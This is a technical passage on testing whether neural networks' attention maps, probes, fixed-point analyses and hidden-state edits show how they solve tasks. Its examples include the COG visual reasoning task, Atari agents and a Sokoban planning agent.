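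A module's name can also mislead. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) compared modules' intermediate outputs with what the modules' names imply, using one dataset of photographs and one of texts, and found that they often differed. This can happen because the networks are usually trained only on the final answer. For "How many dogs are black?", a Filter module could pass all the dogs on unchanged while a sufficiently flexible Count module ignores the ones that aren't black. The network would then give the right count even though neither module did what its name implies. Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy, by training on the intermediate outputs and making some modules less flexible.

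Pahuja and colleagues also found that high accuracy doesn't require modules that match a designer's list. When they replaced Stack-NMN's hand-designed modules with generic ones that learn how to combine their inputs, accuracy on CLEVR stayed at about 90%. Because Stack-NMN mixes all its modules at every step, the module named in a picture may account for only half of the computation. A tester can measure this by running only the highest-weighted module at each step. Pahuja and colleagues did something similar inside their generic modules, keeping only the strongest operation in each learned mixture of arithmetic operations. Accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.0%, so the other operations contributed little to it.

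### Does attention explain the output?

Language researchers had already disputed what attention maps show. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text and then attend to its words to classify it or answer a question. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and for many texts Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

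For example, suppose three word vectors contribute 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 towards the verdict "positive". Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. The weights hardly matter because the three vectors contain nearly the same information. Vectors often overlap like this when a recurrent network has already mixed neighbouring words, as COG's word system does. Neighbouring cells in COG's image system also overlap.

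Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and recorded when the decision changed. Removing the most attended item often did not change it. They also removed items one after another. Ranking the items by gradient, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each attention weight, predicted the effects better than ranking them by the weights themselves. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

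In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, although a network has to compute its weights from the input and learns to do so along with everything else. They argued that a fair challenge would be a whole trained network that attends differently and still gives the same answers. They trained such networks and found them harder to obtain on some datasets than the earlier results suggested. They also recommended first checking whether a task needs attention at all. On two news datasets, networks with uniform weights did about as well as networks with learned ones, so shuffling the learned weights there could hardly have had much effect.

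Their other objection concerns the meaning of "explanation". Even if different weights can give the same output, the actual weights may still be part of how the network produced it. This may be enough for a plausible account of an answer, but a claim that the network carries out the intended steps needs more evidence. If the network is supposed to select the circle by attending to it, moving its attention to another object should change the output. If the output stays the same, either attention isn't selecting the circle or another part of the network can also select it.

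The networks in this dispute mostly applied attention only once per text. In a network with several pondering steps, the shuffle has to cover every step where the object is visible, or the network can still attend to it at an unshuffled step.

### Three studies from 2026

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the hidden state of transformers that control robots and found that the attention maps barely changed. The method needs no retraining. In the last third of the layers, it blends each layer's update to the hidden state with a running average of earlier updates, so information about the target object lasts longer.

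To measure that information, they painted over the object with the image's average colour and computed the relative change in the hidden state, ‖h_masked − h‖ / ‖h‖. In one late layer of the model π0.5, the edit raised this score from 0.056 to 0.087. The attention maps looked much the same with and without the edit, and the share of attention on the object changed little.

Much of the increase was a general rise in sensitivity to the image, because painting over an equally large area away from the object also had more effect after the edit. Zhao and colleagues report that the object's effect was 1.81 times that of these controls before the edit and 1.98 times after it, which implies that the controls' effect rose from about 0.031 to 0.044.

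The robots did behave differently. On the benchmark used for the attention comparison, π0.5's average success rate rose only from 48.2% to 50.1%, but on tasks with changed targets or goals it rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. A tester who looked only at the attention maps would have missed this change. The maps' similarity isn't very surprising, since the edit acts on the hidden state and affects attention only indirectly.

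Attention can also fall on things the network doesn't need. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on number sequences in which each value follows from the two before it, for example as their sum modulo 127. The trained models also attended to values before those two, which might suggest that the models used them.

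In a valid sequence, it is hard to tell whether a model's prediction depends on earlier values as well as the latest two, because the numbers depend on one another and several formulas give the same prediction. The researchers therefore replaced all the values with independent random numbers and checked whether the model still applied the rule to the latest two. When the input named the rule for each step, all four models trained on complete sequences did so every time. Of four models trained with some values hidden, two did so only 64% and 80% of the time. Both kinds of model also attended to earlier values, so the researchers needed the intervention to establish which models depended on those values.

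Chen, Liu and colleagues still find attention useful for suggesting where to look. For models trained with hidden values, they collected the positions that received substantial attention and fitted a formula to the models' predictions on random inputs. For three patterns of hidden values, the formulas matched 90.0% to 98.8% of the predictions. Someone testing a network on COG can likewise use attention maps to choose which object's colour to vary first.

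The best evidence in favour of attention comes from Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They studied vision-language models that write out long reasoning. For each reasoning step, they blocked attention to parts of the image and measured how much less probable the model's own words became. They then trained a linear formula, with one coefficient per attention head, to predict these effects from the attention weights alone.

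On one of the models, Qwen3-VL, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true effects, about the same as the best of the slower methods. Averaging the attention of all heads gave 0.40, little better than the 0.31 for random scores. Attention weights evidently contain much information about what the model uses, but an ordinary attention map, which weights all heads equally, shows little of it.

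The formula must first be trained on real ablations, 32 for each of 2,000 examples. It also transfers imperfectly, reaching only 0.54 when trained on mathematics and tested on documents. Kang and colleagues also report that its fit declines early in chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer, which are often the cases where a tester would most like to trust the maps.

### When a map is good evidence

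An attention map is better evidence of what the network did not use than of what it used. If spatial attention is the only route from the image to the controller, an object whose weight is close to zero at every step can hardly have influenced the answer. A high weight only shows that the object's features were available. To draw either conclusion, the tester has to know that no image information bypasses the attention, which in COG depends on where the network sums over locations.

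If the maps also fit the intended steps clearly better than maps from other questions and other steps do, the tester next moves the attention by hand. Suppose the first image contains a red circle and, at least three cells away, a green triangle. At all five pondering steps, the tester sets the triangle's spatial weight close to 1 and the others close to 0. The second image shows only a square, red in half the runs and green in the rest, and the network must judge whether the square has the same colour as the last circle.

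| How the network selects the colour it stores | Red square | Green square |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial attention has no influence | yes | no |
| Spatial attention alone selects the object | no | yes |
| Feature attention also has to recognise a circle | no | no |

The last row assumes that a network with no stored colour answers "no". As a control, the tester can move the attention to an empty cell, which should change the second row to "no" for both squares. If the network's answers follow the second row in most runs, the map shows how the network chooses the colour to remember. Finding where it keeps that colour after the circle leaves the screen requires examining its hidden state, because there is no longer a circle to attend to.

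## Tracing the hidden state over time

In steps 11 to 15 of the running example, a COG network sees only the third image, which contains a red square. The answer depends on a blue circle that disappeared after step 10, so the state of the controller or the visual short-term memory (vSTM) must differ from what it would have been after a yellow circle. To trace this difference, a tester records the state at every pondering step over many sequences. With 512 units in the controller and 196 numbers in the vSTM, one sequence of 20 steps produces 14,160 numbers, so every tracing method has to summarise them and loses some information.

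### Averages over a task

Yang and colleagues started with the task variance of each controller unit. They ran 256 examples of every task and computed

TV(i, j) = mean over u and t of [r(i, t, u) − r̄(i, t)]²

Here r(i, t, u) is the activity of unit i at step t for example u of task j, and r̄(i, t) is the average activity over all examples of the task at that step. A high value means that the unit's activity depends on which example the network is processing. They divided each unit's values by its largest value, and left out units that hardly varied and tasks with an accuracy below 90%. Units with similar profiles across the tasks formed clusters. Earlier work had suggested that each cluster might support one operation.

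Task variance misses some units that matter. A unit that stays at 1 throughout every colour task and at 0 throughout every shape task has zero task variance, yet it could be what switches the network between the two kinds of task. Averaging over steps also hides when a unit is active. If a unit differs between "yes" (1) and "no" (0) only at the last of five steps, its variance is 0.25 at that step and 0.05 on average. A unit that fluctuates a little at every step can have the same average. And because the examples differ in their instructions as well as their images, a unit that responds only to the colour word in the instruction also has high task variance.

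In their other analysis, Yang and colleagues averaged the controller's activity over all examples and pondering steps of a task to get one point per task. They plotted six tasks and found that the step from a shape task to the corresponding colour task had roughly the same direction and length each time. They took this as a sign that the network builds its tasks from reusable parts.

The wording of the instructions could explain the shared direction more simply. The controller receives words from the instruction at every step, and the instructions for these tasks presumably differ in the words "shape" and "color". A controller that merely passed the word vectors on would also show a shared direction. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the shared direction comes from the wording, but Yang and colleagues report no such control. They also don't report how they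 chose the six tasks, whether the clusters reappear in other training runs, or what happens when one cluster is switched off.

Neither analysis can show whether the hidden state retains the circle's colour, because both average over all examples and so mix the 19 colours together. To follow one colour, a tester has to average separately, for example over 100 sequences with a red circle in the first image and 100 with a green one, and measure the distance between the two mean states at each step. Even if the network stores nothing, the means will be about s · √(2N/n) apart by chance, where N is the number of units, s is each unit's standard deviation across sequences, and n is the number of sequences in each group. For 512 units, s = 0.5 and n = 100, this chance distance is 1.6, and with 1,600 sequences in each group it falls to 0.4. If the measured distance stays well above the chance level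 until step 15, the state still contains something that depends on the circle's colour.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Plots of the first two components are popular because they show the path of the hidden state as a line on a page.

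The directions in which the hidden state varies most aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output most. Suppose the current image moves the state by ±3 along one direction, and the result of comparing two colours moves it by ±1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the image accounts for 90% of the total. But if the output layer gives the second direction three times as much weight, both affect the output equally.

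Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed how large this bias can be. They trained small feedforward networks on 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data. But in a plot of the first two components, the states fell into two groups that depended only on the easy feature. The hard feature was in later components. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature about 5%.

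The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first, and partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads that feature's variance over more directions. Training the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. It disappeared when the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

In COG, the colour of a visible object is probably an easy feature, while whether two colours match is a harder one. A plot of the first two components could therefore show the objects clearly without showing the comparison. Clustering units by task variance could also put some in the wrong group, because in the 2024 experiments even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. A tester can reduce the problem by subtracting the average state for each combination of current image and pondering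 step before computing the components. This leaves the variation due to earlier images.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe avoids the bias towards large variance because the tester chooses the variable in advance. One can train a separate linear classifier with 19 outputs on the hidden state at each pondering step to find the colour of the last circle, then test each classifier on new sequences.

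In the running example, the probe should read red after step 5, change to blue during steps 6 to 10, and still read blue when the blue square appears at step 16. A second probe, trained to read the first circle's colour, might read red the whole time. This would mean that the hidden state also contains the information needed for the shortcut of comparing the square with the first circle. It would not refute the intended procedure, which does not require the network to forget the first circle's colour.

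It is also worth testing a probe at steps other than the one it was trained on. In the vSTM, the forget gate only rescales the old content of each map, so a probe trained at step 10 should still work at step 15 unless new input interferes. If only a newly trained probe works at step 15, the network has changed how it stores the colour.

High accuracy can come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary one fixed, random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

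| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real task but memorises far more. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes the same control as a baseline for judging probes.

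If a control task for COG gives each of the 19 colours its own random label, a probe that can read the colours can learn the labels just as easily, so selectivity would be zero even though the hidden state encodes the colour. A better control assigns random labels to the 19 × 49 = 931 combinations of colour and location. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. One probing method reached 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real one, although other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. When the labels depend on the word, a representation that identifies the word contains the information the probe needs to predict them.

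In a recurrent network, a probe can also score well by reading only how far the sequence has progressed. Suppose the first circle is equally likely to appear on any of four images, and a probe must detect whether a circle has appeared yet. The correct output is "yes" for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of sequences on the first to fourth images, or 62.5% overall. A probe that uses only the image number can output "no" on the first image and "yes" on the others, which is right 75% of the time.

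Two studies show how to control for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's reasoning would succeed. Because patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only information a probe could use. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swapped labels between whole sequences, which preserves the labels' order in time. On a task of combining rearrangements of three objects, the control probes scored about 18%, no better than guessing from position, while the real probe scored 94% on the transformer.

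An untrained network is another necessary baseline. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A recurrent network with random weights also retains traces of recent inputs, so a colour that is still readable a few steps after the circle disappears may not result from training.

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the variable is readable. The controller may hold the colour of a distractor that is irrelevant to every question, or a copy of the circle's colour that the output never uses. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, either. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, so that the pattern of activity reveals almost nothing about what the system computes. They use the term "representation" only for information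 that can be read reliably and that alters behaviour in the expected way when it is changed. A probe cannot test the second condition, which requires editing the state.

### Fixed points

The methods so far treat the states as a collection of points. A recurrent network also has a rule that leads from each state to the next,

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x),

where x stands for the image and the instruction. While these stay the same, so does the rule, and the tester can ask where it leads. A fixed point is a state h* that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*.

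Although the COG paper's introduction mentions an analysis of network dynamics, it reports no fixed points. David Sussillo, one of its authors, had described how to find them with Omri Barak in 2013. The method starts from states that the network has visited and uses gradient descent to minimise

q(h) = ½ · ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

which is half the squared distance that the state would move in one update. At a fixed point, q is zero. The search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. With q = 0.0002, the state moves by √(2q) = 0.02 per update, or at most about 0.1 over the five steps of one image if its speed stays the same, so it may serve as a memory anyway.

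Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes by approximately δₜ₊₁ = J δₜ, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of every unit's next value with respect to every unit's current value. If the displacement lies along an eigenvector of J, each update multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ, so n updates multiply it by λⁿ. When |λ| < 1, the time constant −1/ln|λ| is the number of updates after which about 37% of the displacement remains.

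The arithmetic is the same as for a constant forget gate. The table covers COG's standard setting, with 15 updates, and its hardest setting, where the network has to hold an item for up to seven images, or 35 updates at five per image.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Left after 5 updates | Left after 15 | Left after 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 updates | 3% | 0.003% | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 updates | 59% | 21% | 2.5% |
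| 0.99 | 99.5 updates | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 1 | no decay | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | growth | 128% | 208% | 552% |

Later layers can amplify a trace that has shrunk to 21%, so it isn't necessarily lost. Whether they can recover the colour depends on how much other objects have disturbed the state in the meantime.

A small eigenvalue doesn't rule out memory either. A network with a single unit and the rule h → tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The unit moves to +0.96 from any positive state and to −0.96 from any negative state, so it can store one of two colours indefinitely. The eigenvalue at ±0.96 is only 0.17, which means that the unit quickly returns to the same fixed point after a small disturbance. The table therefore applies only if the network stores the colour as a displacement from one fixed point. If each of the 19 colours has its own fixed point, the network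 can store the colour indefinitely however small the eigenvalues are.

The eigenvalue at 0 is 2, so any small displacement from 0 grows. Running the network forward would hardly ever reveal this fixed point, but minimising q finds it if the search starts between about −0.44 and 0.44. Such unstable points are useful because they often mark the boundary between two outcomes.

Applying this to COG is difficult because the rule changes with every image and every instruction, so the fixed points found for a red square and one question may not exist for a blue square or another question. The analysis also has to treat the controller and the vSTM as one state of 708 numbers, because each affects the other.

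The runs are short, too. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the state covers only 41% of the distance to a fixed point in five steps, and then the image changes. Training rewards the right answer at the fifth step and doesn't require the state to settle, so the fixed points may describe what the network would do in a run of 50 steps that never occurs. (The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a more natural case, because its input stays the same and its training method assumes that the state settles.)

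A tester can instead multiply the matrices J for the states the network passes through. The product shows how a small change at step 5 affects the state at step 20, even if the state never comes near a fixed point. This also reveals losses that an average time constant would obscure. If the trace keeps 99% of its strength in each of 14 updates but only 60% in the one where a new object appears, 52% is left at the end, and most of the loss occurs in that single update.

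Yang and colleagues offer indirect evidence about longer sequences. Doubling the number of images from four to eight had no clear effect on accuracy, and they conclude that the network's solution doesn't depend on the number of images. But they chose the best network separately for each setting, so the result doesn't show that one network can handle both lengths. When there were many distractors, accuracy fell as memory duration increased, which would be consistent with other objects disturbing the memory trace.

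### Finite-state machines from Atari players

If a network moves between a limited number of distinct states, one can try to write its whole procedure as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the input. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for recurrent networks that play Atari games.

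They trained one small network to compress the player's hidden state into a code whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the original from the code. A second network did the same for the image features. They inserted both networks into the player, so that its hidden state and image features had to pass through these codes. If the score dropped, they trained the combined network further to reproduce the original player's choices. Finally, they recorded the codes that occurred and the transitions between them, and merged equivalent states.

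This worked well on three artificial tasks with known solutions. One required no memory, one had useless inputs and required the network to count steps, and one required both the inputs and memory. The researchers recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, the machine was 98% accurate and had 50 states instead of 10.

For the Atari game Pong, Koul and colleagues reduced a machine with 373 states to three, one for each action, and it still achieved the perfect score of 21. The next state depended only on the current image, so they concluded that the player needed no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, they found that the machines followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the image.

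In the harder games, the machine describes the original player less well. In Breakout, the player scored 773 originally, 25 to 85 after the codes were inserted, and 377 to 423 after further training. The score fell partly because the new version did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, a situation too rare for the codes to capture well. A machine extracted from a retrained network may not describe the original, so a tester should compare the scores before and after insertion.

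Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states can hide how a machine works. Merging put frames from quite different moments in a game of Pong in the same state, because it preserves the machine's choices but not the meaning of its states. They started from the unmerged machine and shortened it only where there was no decision to make, for example by replacing a long chain of states with one arrow. This left the decision points, the states from which the next step depends on the image.

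Their Pong machine had a single decision point, which it reached once per round. The two images they compared there looked almost identical, but the ball starts in a slightly different position in even and odd rounds. The player used this difference to choose between two strategies, both of which won the point.

The researchers then removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each change if the score didn't fall beyond a set limit. In all seven Atari games, this removed every decision point, and the scores stayed the same or, in one case, rose slightly. One machine for Space Invaders lost all 102 of its decision points and still scored 1,820. The machines could therefore have played these games without using the screen. In the physical control task Lunar Lander, by contrast, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points and the other kept 230 of 249, so the network's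 observations evidently mattered there.

For Pong, one analysis suggests that the player reacts to images without using memory, while the other suggests that it could follow a memorised sequence without looking at them. Both explanations can fit because the games were deterministic. The same actions always led to the same images, so the image and the time step contained the same information. To distinguish the explanations, a tester would have to move the ball to an unexpected place and see whether the player adapts. The original player responded to the ball's position even though its score didn't depend on doing so, so the pruning result doesn't mean that it ignored the ball.

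COG's sequences are random, which prevents this confusion but makes extraction harder. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and they could not extract a readable machine. They could not tell whether the method had failed or the networks worked by storing many separate sequences. A tester could start with one COG instruction and simple images. If the instruction is to compare a square's colour with that of the last circle, any correct machine needs at least 19 memory states, one for each colour. Finding fewer would rule out the intended procedure, but finding 19 would not confirm it, because every other correct procedure needs them too.

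### LoopVL

Qian and colleagues used several of these ideas to trace the hidden state of LoopVL, the looped vision-language model with the "Visual Aha Moments". It has two 16-layer blocks, L and H, and runs them in the order L, L, L, H, twice, for a total of 128 layer calls. Each part of the image keeps its own position in the hidden state throughout, so the researchers could follow it from call to call. They used 32 questions from two benchmarks.

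They first measured how far each call moved the state at the image positions. The changes were about as large in the second cycle as in the first, so the second cycle does not just pass on a finished result. Next, they tested how well a linear probe could recover the original image features. Recovery varied from call to call and was worse at the end than at the start. The features may have been lost, or the model may have stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

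The third measure compares the model's intermediate predictions with its final one. After every layer, Qian and colleagues passed the state through the model's output layer to get probabilities for the first word it would produce. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final probabilities and these intermediate ones, which is zero when the two match. If the model ends with 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no", intermediate probabilities of 30% and 70% give a divergence of 0.79. The divergence stayed fairly high for most of the run and fell sharply during the last H call.

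The output layer was trained to decode final states, and it may misread earlier ones that already contain the answer, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The divergence also has to reach zero at the end, whether the answer is right or wrong. These results therefore don't show that the model decides at the last moment.

Accuracy on the benchmark MMStar was 63.5% with the model's usual two cycles, 58.2% with three and 24.0% with four. If the state had settled at a fixed point after two cycles, further cycles would have changed nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the update rule is not exactly the same in each cycle. The model feeds the original image features back in at the start of each cycle, with a strength learned separately for that cycle.

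Qian and colleagues also intervened on the hidden state in one experiment. They blocked changes to the state at the image positions in the second cycle, either in the trained model or in a version trained with this restriction from the start. The unrestricted model was the most accurate on all four benchmarks, so the changes in the second cycle are useful. But blocking them all at once doesn't show what they contain. For a question about the colour of a car, the second cycle might refine the colour, locate the car, or combine the two. The traces can't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers did not replace the state at the car's position with the state from an image of a differently coloured car to see whether the answer changed to that car's colour.

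## Editing the hidden state to test what it does

To find out whether a COG network uses a colour that a probe can read from its hidden state, a tester has to edit the state and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The usual edits are copying in values from another run (patching), moving the state along a direction found by a probe (steering), and removing such a direction (erasure).

### Three edits and their controls

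Suppose the first image contains a blue circle, the second shows only a square, and the instruction is to name the colour of the last circle. The tester edits the state between the two images to make the network answer "yellow". A question with 19 possible answers is better than a yes/no question, because a network damaged by the edit will rarely answer "yellow" by chance. The percentages below are invented.

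| Edit | "Yellow" | "Blue" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Patch from a run with a yellow circle | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| Patch from a run with another blue circle | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Push towards yellow | 71% | 14% | 15% |
| Random push of the same size | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| Erase the colour directions | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| Erase random directions, with a change of the same size | 1% | 91% | 8% |

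Only the shift to "yellow" shows that the network gets its colour answer from the edited part of the state. A fall in accuracy could just mean that the edit broke something. The network still answered "blue" 5% of the time after patching, 14% after steering and 6% after erasure, so the three methods would look about equally effective if this were the only measure.

A patch copies everything at its location, including the position of the donor's circle and traces of the donor's distractors. The control is a patch from a run with the same answer, here one with a blue circle elsewhere in the image. If this patch also changed many answers, patching itself would be causing the changes. Interchange accuracy summarises the results of many patches.

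Steering is more selective. A linear probe has a weight vector w for each colour and scores a state h by the dot product w·h. The edit

h′ = h + a·w

raises that colour's score by a·‖w‖². Its weakness is that the probe may have found a direction that merely varies with the colour. One control is a random direction scaled to the same length. Another uses vectors from an untrained probe, which still has its random starting weights, and applies them at the same places and times. Both are rather easy to beat in a large state. With 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so it hardly touches anything in particular. A harder control pushes the state along the difference between two runs that have the same circle but different distractors.

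Erasure sets a score to zero:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)·w.

For 19 colours, the tester may have to remove up to 18 directions, because only the differences between the scores matter. The tester should then train a new probe to check that the colour is gone. As with zeroing a unit, a score of zero may be abnormal, so setting it to its average is often safer. With erasure, the tester can't predict a new answer, only which abilities will fail and which will survive. For instance, the network might be predicted to lose the circle's colour but keep its location. Erasure is most useful for refuting a claim, as when Sutter and colleagues deleted the supposed carry variable from Llama and Llama still added correctly. Researchers have also ablated probe directions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

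### States the network never visits

Any of these edits can create a state that no sequence of images would produce. COG's controller is a GRU, whose units stay between −1 and 1 because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a number in that range. If a push adds 0.5 to a unit at 0.9, the result is 1.4, which the network has never had to process. Editing only the visual short-term memory (vSTM) can also create an abnormal combination, in which the vSTM holds yellow while the controller still holds blue.

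This can make a correct hypothesis fail, because the network malfunctions or uses the unedited copy instead. It can also make a wrong one succeed, because a strong enough push towards yellow might act directly on the output layer and produce the word "yellow" whatever the question. The tester can check for this by asking for the colour of the current square, which the edit shouldn't affect. Increasing the strength gradually also helps. The answer should change by the time the probe's score for yellow reaches the level found in real runs with a yellow circle.

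### A Sokoban agent trained without a planner

The most complete series of such tests concerns a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is a stack of convolutional LSTMs, whose states are maps with one cell for each square of the board. The version in these studies has three layers with 32 maps each and runs through all three layers three times before every move. These passes, called ticks, correspond to COG's pondering steps. The filters are 3 by 3, so information can spread from square to square, which it can't do in COG's vSTM.

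The agent was trained only by reinforcement learning, and no part of it was designed to simulate the game or search through moves. Yet it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move, as it would if it used the time to plan. But learned rules of thumb that take several ticks to finish could have the same effect.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside the network. They defined two variables for every square:

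- The box direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".
- The agent direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent later does, so the researchers took the labels from complete games. They trained linear probes, with only 160 weights each, to predict each label from the 32 numbers at the same square. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the raw observation of the board.

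The probes were scored by macro F1, which gives each of the five labels equal weight, because most squares have the label "never". If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would have 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.19. By this measure, the hidden-state probes did far better than the baseline in all three layers. Letting the probes read the surrounding 3 by 3 patch of squares helped the baseline considerably but the hidden-state probes very little, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

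The baseline is fairly weak, though, because a probe on the raw observation uses one or nine squares, while the hidden state at a single square has already combined information from much of the board. An untrained network would be a stricter comparison because it also combines information from neighbouring squares.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' readings came steadily closer to what the agent eventually did.

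Pictures of the readings suggest that routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, with several growing at once. In one level, the early reading shows a route that takes a box down a short corridor. This would block the agent's way to another box, and within a few ticks the route changes to a longer one that works. In other levels, two boxes first have routes to the same target, and then one is rerouted. Routes even appear in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, although in some of these the plan later vanishes for no known reason.

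Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as a search that runs from both ends and evaluates plans. The pictures fit this interpretation, but they come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't show what caused a bad route to disappear.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels with a short and a long route. In one set, the agent could take either route to the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box along either route to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved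 the level by the long route.

The table gives success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five untrained probes scaled to a similar length. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, untrained | Box's route, trained | Box's route, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
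| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, because a badly damaged agent would be unlikely to solve the level. But the untrained probes succeed surprisingly often. The standard deviations of their success rates are about as large as the averages, so some random vectors must have worked in many levels and others in almost none. With only two routes, anything that makes the agent avoid the short one sends it along the long one. A vector could do this without representing "never" in the network. Levels with three routes would distinguish the two explanations, since the edit would also have to determine which of the longer routes the agent takes.

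Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards the right plan in levels it normally fails, and report that the results support the same conclusion. Such tests are valuable because damaging the hidden state seldom turns a failure into a success.

### The disagreement over hard levels

In a concurrent study, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on the hard levels of a standard collection. Instead of adding the probe's vector once, they made the smallest change that raises the score of the desired direction to a chosen value α:

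h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) · p / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

The difference matters when another move already has a much higher score. Suppose "up" has a score of 4 and "right" has 12, and the vector for "up" has a squared length of 4 and is at right angles to the vector for "right". Adding the "up" vector once raises "up" to 8, so "right" still leads. With α = 30, the 2024 method adds 6.5 times the "up" vector, which raises "up" to 30, and it also lowers "right" to 0.

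The researchers measured how often the edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Some edits would have pushed a box into a position it could never leave, so the researchers also calculated a best-case rate, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock.

| Probe | Predictive score (F1) | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
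| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

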